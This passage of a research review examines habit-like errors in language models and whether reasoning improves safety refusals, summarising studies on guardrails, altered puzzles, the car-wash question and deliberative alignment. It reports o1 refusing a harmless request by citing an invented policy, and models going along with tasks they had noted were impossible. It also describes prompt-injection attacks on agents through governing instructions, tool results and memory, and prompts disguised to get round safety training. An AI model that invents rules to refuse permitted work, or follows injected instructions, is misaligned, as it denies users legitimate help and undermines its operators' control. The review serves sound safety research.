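In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Their system would have plenty of intelligence but no goals, and its only output would be probabilities. It could serve as a guardrail, meaning a check that an AI's output must pass before it can affect the world. For each action that an agent proposes, the guardrail would:

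1. consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule
2. estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them
3. block the action if that probability is above a threshold.

The guardrail would compare the action with the rule and the threshold without needing to hold either as a goal. The preference for avoiding harm comes from the people who set them. A crude word filter also works without goals, but it catches only the words on its list, while the Scientist AI is meant to forecast consequences that nobody has listed.

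*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more exact test. Its guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the action goes ahead with the log-odds if it does not, where the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose a server has a 1 per cent chance of failing without the patch and a 5 per cent chance with it. The log-odds are −4.60 and −2.94, a difference of about 1.65. If the threshold is 1, the guardrail blocks the patch. If the guardrail had wrongly estimated the second probability at 2 per cent, the difference would have been only 0.70, and it would have allowed the patch.

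The safety proof in the 2026 paper gives conditions under which training is unlikely to produce a system that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It does not cover an isolated error like the one just described, because Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. Human slips are isolated errors too, so the proof does not protect against the AI errors most like them.

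Their system can estimate a probability directly, or it can first generate intermediate statements and average over them. They liken the direct estimate to fast, intuitive thinking and the longer method to slow reasoning. A harm check can therefore be fast. An agent that acts by reflex, combined with a guardrail that answers by reflex, would still weigh one consequence of each action before taking it, which is part of what deliberation involves, even though neither component reasons at length.

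Nobody yet knows how well a Scientist AI would work. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build it, said in July 2026 that donated computing power would be essential for training and evaluating its core components (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The design shows that checking for harm does not logically require goals, but it is not evidence that the check would be accurate.

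### How software differs from a person

Fatigue and mind-wandering are among the most common explanations for human slips. A nurse, for example, may be less careful at the end of a long shift. Software does not tire or get bored, so if a language model gives a harmful answer, we need a different explanation.

People can also run the same software many times on the same question and compare the results. Suppose a model gives the dangerous dose in 20 per cent of independent runs and the right one in the rest. Taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 10 per cent with three runs and about 6 per cent with five. This doesn't help with an error the model makes every time. Bengio and colleagues intend the Scientist AI to give the same result whenever it receives the same question, so repeating the question would not reveal its errors.

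Developers can apply the same check at every step, whereas pilots skip checklists or recite them from memory. But a check applied every time can still give wrong results. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program while letting through every safe one, if danger depends on what a program does. Such a guardrail would require a general method for telling which programs are dangerous, and none can exist. A finite blacklist can't catch every dangerous program either, because there are infinitely many. The proof concerns guardrails that must judge all possible programs correctly, so it doesn't rule out guardrails that also block some safe programs, or guardrails for agents that can use only a few commands.

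Another difference is that software may have no stored intention for a monitor to check its output against. The physician who wrote 5 milligrams knew that she meant 0.5. A model that answers at once has only the user's request and any instructions from its developers. A monitor could compare the answer with these and detect that it ignores the kidney disease, but not if the doctor forgot to mention the disease.

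A model that writes out a plan before acting gives a monitor something closer to an intention, so the monitor can detect actions that depart from the plan. It would still miss a harmful plan that the model carried out exactly.

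## Experiments on habit-like errors in language models

To test whether language models make habit-like errors, researchers have changed one detail of a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong. An error on the changed problem resembles a slip only if the model detected the new detail and was capable of answering correctly.

### Familiar problems with one change

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built 164 altered problems for *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. Eighty are simplified versions of well-known logic puzzles. The other 84 come from a set of 220 competition mathematics problems, including some from AIME, a difficult American contest for school students. A language model proposed five changes to each of the 220, and a second model and a human annotator then removed any of the 1,100 altered versions that were contradictory or unsolvable or that had the same answer as the original.

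One puzzle concerns a pair of rabbits that are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model, which is trained to write a long reasoning trace before its final answer, concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile and worked out the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the usual puzzle. Another problem included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which a model treated as a typing error.

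Some wrong answers come from misreading the question. To exclude these, Jang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the changed condition. Their main measure is the percentage of correct answers among the runs that passed this test. If eight of a model's ten runs pass and four of those eight give the correct answer, the model scores 50 per cent, regardless of the other two runs.

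The experiments compared reasoning models with similar models that had no reasoning training. They also tested some models with and without thinking mode, the setting that turns on the reasoning trace.

| Models compared | Altered AIME problems, without and with reasoning | Altered puzzles, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B | 59% and 49% | 41% and 39% |
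| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 55% and 49% | 66% and 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% and 33% | 74% and 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% and 24% | 74% and 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% and 50% | 70% and 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% and 57% | 80% and 66% |

Here, the models usually made more habit-like errors with reasoning, whereas the analogy would lead us to expect fewer. The AIME gap between QwQ-32B and its base model is uncertain, because their scores have margins of error of 7 to 8 points and the ranges overlap. The gap for Qwen3-235B is too large to be explained by margin of error, and the comparison is cleaner because the same model answered in both modes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode made almost no difference on the AIME problems but lowered its puzzle score by 14 points.

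The choice of measure also matters. QwQ-32B registered the changed condition in 98 per cent of its puzzle runs, against 73 per cent for its base model. Across all runs, it solved 38 per cent of the puzzles, against 30 per cent for the base model. Its reasoning seems to have helped it notice the change without making it better at acting on it.

Some of the problems may be faulty. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) removed near-duplicates and items with ambiguous or poorly defined answers before reusing the rest.

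### How long reasoning drifts

Jang and colleagues also tried to find out where in the reasoning the familiar solution took over. Their contamination ratio works as follows:

1. Split the reasoning into paragraphs.
2. Convert each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. Compare each paragraph with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one.
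4. Calculate the proportion of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution.

The ratio is the percentage of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution. Ratios below about 40 per cent hardly affected accuracy, perhaps because a model can try the familiar method and then drop it. Above that level, accuracy fell sharply. When reasoning models got a problem wrong, the ratio tended to rise as the reasoning went on. The models without long reasoning showed no consistent pattern.

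This looks rather like a capture error. But people usually make them when they stop paying attention, whereas these models drifted while writing out their reasoning at length.

Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33 to 54 per cent, but lowered its score on the original versions from 75 to 31 per cent. A user who doesn't know whether a problem is unusual therefore can't know how much reasoning to allow. Hints that the problem contained no typing errors, or that the model should follow the instructions as given, raised the score on the altered problems to between 38 and 45 per cent.

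A model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a medical question on which Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 kept the same answer whichever step of their reasoning the researchers removed. The contamination ratio alone therefore can't show that the drift caused the errors. The experiment with shorter reasoning is better evidence, because changing the reasoning also changed the answers.

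### Habits formed within a session

The habits in these experiments came from training, but psychologists can also create a habit in people within a single session. People who have solved several problems by a long method often keep using it when a shorter one would work, a tendency known as a mental set.

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama models for a mental set, the tendency to keep using a familiar method when a simpler one would work. The test used six sums with a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, which only requires adding 5 and 9, and six without one, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?. If the longer sums had created a mental set, the models should have done worse on the shortcut sums afterwards. In five of six comparisons they did as well or better. Haq and colleagues still infer a mental set, because the models took three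 steps instead of one when told to reason step by step. However, the models may only have been following that instruction.

The answer key also seems to be faulty. Three of the twelve answers that Haq and colleagues print are wrong, two of them for shortcut sums. For example, they give 15 as the answer to 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, when it should be 16. No model scored above four out of six on the shortcut sums or five out of six on the others, which are the scores a model would get under this key if it answered every sum correctly. The study is therefore very weak evidence either way.

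*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that language models' errors fell into categories in much the same proportions as people's, but the models showed weaker and less consistent order effects. This fits the idea that a model's habits come mainly from its training and less from what it has just been doing.

### Riddles without the trick

Newer models still make habit-like errors, although one made very few in one experiment. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

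Nine models answered each version ten times with thinking mode off. They got 85 per cent of the riddles right but only 51 per cent of the altered versions. In 91 per cent of their errors on the altered versions, they looked for a trick. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 99 per cent on the riddles to 30 per cent on the altered versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 98 to 91.

Fascendini and colleagues measured how familiar each riddle was by giving the models its first few words and scoring how closely they reproduced the rest. The better a model knew a riddle's wording, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly. This supports Reason's rule about defaulting to the familiar more firmly than the diaries did, because the researchers measured familiarity separately from the errors. But familiarity does not make the error inevitable.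 Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word, yet only Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on the altered versions.

A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, answering 50 per cent of the riddles and 80 per cent of the altered versions correctly. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people are better at adapting their strategy to the problem. However, they excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so their participants mostly had no memorised answer. They would have to test people who know the riddles by heart to compare habits fairly.

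It is also reasonable to suspect a trick when someone describes an ordinary event and asks how it is possible. Fascendini and colleagues accept that the models' guess may be statistically sensible, but object that the models did not check whether this question needed one.

### The car wash

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? Most language models said to walk, although the car has to be there.

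Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly seven models preferred walking to driving at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They asked about trips to a car wash and, for comparison, to a coffee shop. The preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both, and the need to bring the car to the car wash lowered it by a roughly constant amount. For six of the models, this reduction was too small to outweigh a short distance, and they did not switch to driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

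In the fish-shop example, a reminder similarly added a fixed amount to one schema, but the stronger schema still prevailed. The similarity is in the pattern of answers, since Li and colleagues did not look at the mechanism inside the models.

The seventh model's answer was to drive, but it favoured walking only weakly even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that a model accounted for the car. To address this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden condition, such as replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. If a model's answer depends on the condition, the edit should change the answer.

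Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right action every time the condition applied, but it also behaved as if the condition applied in 18 per cent of runs where it did not. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 92 and 31 per cent. For human raters they were 96 and 10 per cent, which slightly overstates human performance because the same ratings were used to choose which questions to keep. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two cases as well as the raters did. Some of the models' success therefore came from a habit of choosing the cautious option.

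Telling four of the models to think step by step hardly changed how well they discriminated. *BrainBench* (2026) also found mixed results for thinking mode. Claude Opus with thinking did best on questions that invite a wrong default assumption, with 87 per cent right. On questions that depend on a negation or an exception, GPT-5.4 with thinking did worst, with 47 per cent right.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions with an impossible premise, such as igniting a lighter 50 metres under water, and added irrelevant numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, rejecting the premise 55 per cent of the time. Eight models rejected it less than 30 per cent of the time. Models did worse on questions with more irrelevant numbers. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept questions that a strong model had failed,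 so their figures show that the weakness persists but not how often it affects ordinary users. The newest Claude and GPT models in these experiments came out in April 2026, and their successors may do better.

### Consistent and scattered errors

A model can get a question wrong by repeatedly giving the same wrong answer or by giving a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by asking a model the same question many times and splitting its average error:

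error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one run to the next. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose two models answer a question with four options, and each is right once in ten runs. One model picks the same wrong option in all nine of its other runs, while the second spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. We can write an answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so that the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). A wrong answer differs from it by 1 in two places, so its squared error is 2. Both models are wrong nine times in ten, so their average squared error is 1.8.

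| | Same wrong option | Errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) |
| Bias² | 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 | 0.9² + 3 × 0.3² = 1.08 |
| Variance | 1.8 − 1.62 = 0.18 | 1.8 − 1.08 = 0.72 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.18 / 1.8 = 0.10 | 0.72 / 1.8 = 0.40 |

Human slips take predictable forms. The Welsh bus driver took his usual route, not a random one. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) reports that people's answers to logic problems also follow systematic patterns. In a capture error, habit leads a person to one particular wrong action, so the error is a form of bias. A model that fails differently every time is therefore a poor match for human slips.

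However, the ratio also depends on how often the model is right. If the model with the consistent error were right six times in ten, its error-incoherence would be 0.60, higher than that of the model with scattered errors, even though the same habit caused every error. A nurse who gives the usual drug by mistake one time in a hundred would score 0.99. Researchers trying to identify a habit therefore also need to check whether the wrong answers match.

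The critical post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* similarly objects that, by the study's definition, a model with very little error can be highly incoherent and a rock is perfectly coherent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, fixing bugs in real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In each setting, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. The main results used an error measure based on log probabilities, but squared error gave similar results.

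*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment does not settle whether longer reasoning makes models more incoherent, because it sorts questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the result. Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by comparing long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were much more incoherent but about as accurate. Even so, long reasoning may be a sign that a run is already going badly. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all except Claude Sonnet 4.

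The altered problems seem to produce a different sort of error than science questions do, because long reasoning traces on them tend to drift towards one familiar solution. This is probably because Jang and colleagues chose problems with a strongly familiar wrong answer, which most science questions lack. The contrast resembles one in patients with frontal lobe damage, who could be either stuck on one response or easily distracted.

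The car wash study offers some evidence that habit-like errors recur when a model is asked the same question again. Li and colleagues asked each question seven times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the overcautious answer in most runs on 19 of the 100 questions without the hidden condition. If its errors had occurred at random at its overall rate of 18 per cent, only two or three questions would have had errors in most runs.

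Such errors are also hard to remove by averaging. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same.

### Whether the model knew better

When a language model makes an error, researchers can test whether it could have acted correctly by returning to the point just before the error and prompting it again. With a person who made a slip, they usually have to guess, as Nowinski and colleagues did with the pilots who followed their usual airway.

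The simplest way to test whether a model knows an answer it got wrong is to repeat the question. If the question has four options, random guessing is right one time in four, so one right answer in ten tries is no evidence that the model knows the answer. An occasional right answer to an open question is better evidence, because it is harder to guess.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also fail to reveal knowledge that it has. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave the right answer to the car wash question in twenty attempts. When the prompt made the model set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85 per cent of the time. That prompt didn't tell the model that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model must already have been able to work that out.

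This prompt worked much less well inside a longer one. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the same framework, used alone, led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer in all 100 runs. Inside a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it succeeded in at most 30 per cent of runs. Reminders for pilots are also less effective if they are easy to miss.

Rewording a question may give away the missing fact, and a right answer then shows only that the model can use what it is told. Li and colleagues added a clause to some questions saying that the couch was far too heavy to carry, and to others a clause of similar length about its light grey cover. The clause about the weight helped the models that had been missing the condition, while the clause about the cover made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from the extra words alone. The test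 still doesn't show that those models would have thought of the weight unprompted.

A reworded question can also produce right answers for the wrong reason. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource in the question was unavailable, its accuracy stayed almost the same on questions where the hidden condition applied. But overcautious answers rose from 12 to about 43 per cent on the paired questions without that condition, a harm the researchers would have missed had they not used pairs.

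Wu and colleagues tested most directly whether models had the knowledge they failed to act on. They took the cases in which four models had pointed out that a task was impossible but gone along with it anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact alone. All four rejected the impossible premise in more than 90 per cent of these cases.

But these models' answers had already mentioned the problem, so there was little doubt that the models had the relevant knowledge. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test on answers that never mentioned the problem, which made up 31 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and about 60 per cent of those from several weaker models. Those cases are the most like slips, and it would be most useful to know whether the model had the knowledge in them.

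Wu and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Telling a model to first check whether the task was possible worked better than making it write a formal verdict before answering. They suggest that the verdict was sometimes perfunctory and did not affect the rest of the answer, as when a pilot calls out a setting without looking at the switch.

A model that detects a problem and carries on is a little like the person who put the chain on the door while thinking it was not what they wanted. But the model may have carried on because training also rewards models for doing what users ask. Asking it again can show that it has learned that a lighter won't work under water, but not why it gave instructions for lighting one there.

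## Experiments on reasoning before a refusal

To test whether deliberation catches harms, researchers can send a model harmful requests with thinking mode on and then off, and compare how often it refuses. They also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because a model with a strong enough habit of refusing would refuse every harmful request without being any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

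### OpenAI's deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a training method in the hope that reasoning would make models safer. At the time, safety-trained models still complied with some malicious requests and refused some harmless ones. OpenAI attributed these errors partly to the models having to "respond instantly", even in complicated cases. The models had also learned the rules only indirectly, from large numbers of labelled examples.

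The method has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the written safety policy in the prompt, and collect responses in which the model's reasoning refers to it.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on these responses, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. Improve the reasoning by trial and error, using a second model that can see the policy to score the results.

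In its system card for o1, the first model in this series, OpenAI (2024) compared it with the older GPT-4o. On a set of difficult harmful requests, 92 per cent of o1's answers were safe, compared with 71 per cent of GPT-4o's. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), o1 answered 94 per cent and GPT-4o 92 per cent. On requests that combined text and images, o1 gave slightly fewer safe answers than GPT-4o, 96 per cent compared with 99, but it answered 96 per cent of the harmless requests, while GPT-4o answered 48 per cent.

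These were large gains, but o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than whether they reason first. Training might have taught o1 the policy so well that its reasoning before each answer made little difference. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) wrote in the paper accompanying the announcement that they hoped to train models to be "right for the right reasons", but comparing two differently trained models can't show whether they succeeded.

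Reasoning could also lead o1 to refuse needlessly. One user asked for a study plan to send to a Chinese university. The model's reasoning mentioned that universities warn applicants against cheating with AI, then cited a nonexistent policy against writing the text, and the model refused. An automatic monitor flagged 91 invented policies in about 102,000 responses.

Other researchers tried the approach on open models. For *STAR-1* (2025), they wrote policies for eight categories of harm, had a model reason about 41,000 requests using the relevant policy, and selected 1,000 examples for training. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports that reasoning models generally follow written specifications better than models that answer directly, although this comparison, too, is between different models. Its researchers reduced safety violations further by structuring the reasoning so that the model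 first worked on being helpful, then applied the safety rules, and finally checked its draft against every rule. Doctors also benefited from a structure to follow, having gained little from only being told to slow down.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on the safety reasoning of larger ones and sampled eight responses to each harmful request. In a significant fraction of the cases where a model had first given an unsafe answer, more than half of its answers were safe. The unsafe answers also left the model in an internal state closer to that of the original model, before the safety training, which is rather like a capture error, where an old habit takes over from the intended action.

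Choosing the answer that least resembled the original model's behaviour reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on average. Choosing the answer the model was most certain about increased them by 46 to 87 per cent. The method also lowered scores by about 8 per cent on maths problems and 11 per cent on general knowledge questions. Those scores don't measure whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests more often.

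### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning starts

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether written reasoning affects the decision to refuse in four downloadable models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the 2,500 harmful prompts were disguised to get around safety training, because the models already refused most of the standard ones. Another 2,885 prompts were harmless but looked suspicious. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four automatic classifiers judged it to be one.

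For each token of text, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that depends on that token and everything before it. Ri and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen refusal than to a randomly chosen compliant answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The accuracy of the probe's yes-or-no predictions, averaged over refusals and compliant answers, was between 76 and 88 per cent. A similar probe given only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance.

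The model has processed the whole prompt before it starts to reason. Ri and colleagues found that the signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. The model therefore seems to form a response to the request as a whole before writing anything.

But an outcome can be predictable even if the reasoning is necessary. A teacher may be able to predict which pupils will get a long division right, but the pupils still have to work it out. Ri and colleagues accept that early predictability is not a fault in itself, since some requests are clear enough to decide at once. They therefore also tested what happened when they changed the reasoning.

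### Cutting the reasoning short

In one experiment, they generated eight reasoning traces for each prompt and cut each trace after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each cut trace. If q is the proportion of these answers that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is:

4q(1 − q)

The measure is 0 when all eight answers agree, 0.44 when one differs from the other seven, and 1 when they are evenly split. If each answer were a coin toss, the average would be 0.875. The average was below 0.2 for all four models after a fifth of the trace, and it fell further as the traces got longer. An average of 0.2 could mean that four traces in five always led to the same outcome and the other one led to an even split.

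Ri and colleagues conclude that the rest of the reasoning mostly continues in a direction set at the start. But their measure only compares answers from the same truncated reasoning trace, so it would be zero even for a model that always complied after a fifth of its reasoning and always refused after all of it. More reasoning did change the overall rates somewhat, tending to make three of the models comply more and GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. Forcing the models to reason past their normal stopping point changed little.

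Pathmanathan and Huang found that a second attempt often gives a safe answer. This need not conflict with Ri and colleagues' result, because Pathmanathan and Huang sampled each response from the start, while Ri and colleagues kept the start fixed. If both sets of models behave the same way, most of the variation arises in the opening part of the reasoning.

Some traces alternate between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, which might give a reader a different impression. A model may write that a request looks dangerous, then that the user probably has a good reason, and then that it should refuse after all. Ri and colleagues had three language models label the sentences in traces from 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15 and 34 per cent of traces changed direction at least once.

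For each change, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 answers from each point. Between 71 and 92 per cent of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the rate of refusal. About three-quarters of the changes happened when at least 95 per cent of the answers already had the same outcome. The test would miss some modest effects, since an increase from 50 refusals to 60 would probably not be significant with samples of this size. The labels were also uncertain, as all three labelling models gave the same label to only 64 per cent of the sentences in a check.

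The changes that had a significant effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction of the text. So these models sometimes deliberate about safety, but much less often than their traces suggest.

### Turning thinking on

Ri and colleagues then compared the same models with and without reasoning. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt in each condition and took the majority outcome. This outcome was the same in both conditions for between 70 and 97 per cent of prompts.

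Where reasoning changed the outcome, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more compliant, so they refused fewer harmless requests but also helped with more harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B became less compliant. Ri and colleagues found similar results with more lenient measures that counted small shifts, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

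Hybrid models can run with thinking mode on or off, but turning it off may not remove all reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes their non-thinking mode as a softened form of thinking, because some reasoning leaks into answers that are meant to be direct. Comparing the two modes could therefore understate what reasoning contributes. This would not explain why three of the models gave more harmful answers with thinking mode on.

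### Reminders and extra training

The models seldom deliberated about safety unprompted, so developers might try to make them do it. Ri and colleagues tested nine published methods for doing this. SafePath, for instance, starts the reasoning with a short sentence about thinking of safety first, and STAR-1 trains the model further on 1,000 worked examples. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with and the second is the percentage of harmless requests it refused, so lower is better for both.

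| Model | No added method | SafePath | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 and 6 | 68 and 14 | 41 and 46 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71 and 21 | 31 and 49 | 39 and 50 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47 and 39 | 32 and 72 | 36 and 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27 and 45 | 23 and 49 | 72 and 15 |

None of the nine methods improved both figures for any model. STAR-1 made all kinds of refusals more common in the three smaller models, but less common in GPT-OSS-20B, which already refused a lot. These failures don't show that OpenAI's training failed, because OpenAI used far more computing power and its own data, and added a reinforcement learning stage that STAR-1 lacks.

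The reminders also made the models change direction less often. In Phi-4-Reasoning, each of the three methods that add text during the reasoning reduced changes of direction that affected the answer by at least 64 per cent. A reminder to consider safety seems to have worked less like a prompt to look at the switch than like an instruction to say that it is off.

### Other models and agents

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, found that the effect of thinking mode varied with a model's size. They gave Qwen3 models 1,128 harmful requests with thinking on and off, and had a language model rate how harmful the answers were and how easily someone could act on them. Thinking made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) riskier. It made mid-sized models safer, with more refusals and answers that were harder to act on.

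Gao and colleagues attribute the last result to an "always-help" tendency, in which the model uses its reasoning to find a legitimate purpose for a malicious request. They may be right, but each end of the pattern rests on a single model. They also tested no harmless requests, so the mid-sized models may have refused more requests of every kind.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning made Qwen3-8B more compliant. The choice of requests may explain the difference. In Ri and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B without any added method complied with about 12 per cent of one standard set of harmful requests, but with 86 per cent of the disguised ones. Perhaps reasoning helps a model recognise an openly harmful request, but also gives it more opportunity to find reasons for accepting a false justification.

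Gao and colleagues tested 19 reasoning models and found that those with more harmful content in their traces also gave riskier answers, with a correlation of about 0.92. The traces may have caused the risky answers. But the correlation is equally compatible with the early decision that Ri and colleagues describe, because a model that had already decided to help would produce both a harmful trace and a harmful answer.

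Reasoning also had little overall effect on refusals in some more capable models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. The rate at which the models openly declined requests changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, but this is a net figure and could hide many changes in both directions. Reasoning did change how Qwen3-32B refused. The share of refusals without any explanation fell from 18 to 9 per cent, and the share with an ethical justification rose from 75 to 83 per cent. A user would probably have thought the model more conscientious when it reasoned, although it declined about as often.

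*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to agents. The agents ordered food, helped customers in shops and booked travel in a simulation, while an attacker tried to make them break a safety rule. The attack could come through the user's instructions, the surroundings (such as a product description), the agent's memory, the results from its software tools, or its governing instructions. Four agents could run with thinking on or off: Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.

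When an attacker altered the governing instructions, reasoning made all four agents more likely to fail in all three settings, by up to 42 percentage points. When the attack came through the user's instructions, reasoning reduced Kimi-K2's failures by 2 to 16 points and increased Qwen-Plus's by 14 to 30. Reasoning made Claude Haiku 4.5 somewhat better at resisting false memories. Each figure comes from only about 50 tasks, so a change of 2 points may reflect a single task, but the largest changes are too big to dismiss that way.

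Zheng and colleagues suggest that reasoning amplifies a model's existing tendencies. A model inclined to scrutinise information does so more thoroughly when it reasons, and one inclined to trust its instructions finds better reasons to follow them. This would also explain why reasoning changed the behaviour of Ri and colleagues' models in different directions, though neither study tested the explanation directly.

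A written reminder of the safety rules helped more. Adding the applicable rules to the prompts of all seven agents in the benchmark reduced failures from 20.3 to 4.6 per cent when the attack came through the user's instructions. The reminder helped much less when the attack came through tool results or governing instructions, and agents still failed more than 40 per cent of the time in those cases. Similarly, a checklist is of little use to a pilot if someone has tampered with the instruments. The failure rates don't show whether the reminder also stopped agents from carrying out legitimate orders.

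### A fast check learned in training

If a model's answer is effectively fixed before it starts to write, its reasoning can't change the result, so the model isn't deliberating, however thoughtful the text looks. The reasoning is more like a pilot's "sing-song" response to a checklist, given out of habit.

If the written reasoning seldom changes the decision, a faster process must do much of the checking. These models distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones, and much of that distinction is already present in the hidden state at the first token. This is a problem for premise 3 of the analogy, because a system that answers at once may still check for harm as part of its quick response. People also correct some errors before they could have thought about them.

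Ri and colleagues don't know when in training the fast check arises, but practice may partly explain it. Safety training rewards a model for refusing many dangerous requests, which resembles the consistent practice that made people's letter searches automatic. Deliberative alignment may also work partly this way, since a model trained on thousands of reasoned refusals could learn to anticipate the verdict along with the reasoning. OpenAI's gains would then be real even if o1 often didn't need its reasoning to decide whether to refuse.

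A fast check can also wrongly refuse harmless requests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) includes, for comparison, a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests immediately, with a fixed line in place of real reasoning. After this training, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters refused 83.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions. It had apparently learned to react to alarming words, so it would treat a question about killing a computer process much like one about killing a person.

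### Harmful requests and harmful side effects

The most detailed of these experiments used fairly small models, with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters. Reasoning may help the largest commercial models more, and the same trade-off doesn't necessarily apply to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless answers to harmful requests and some of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. This is evidence that developers can improve both at once, but it doesn't show how much is due to reasoning and how much to training.

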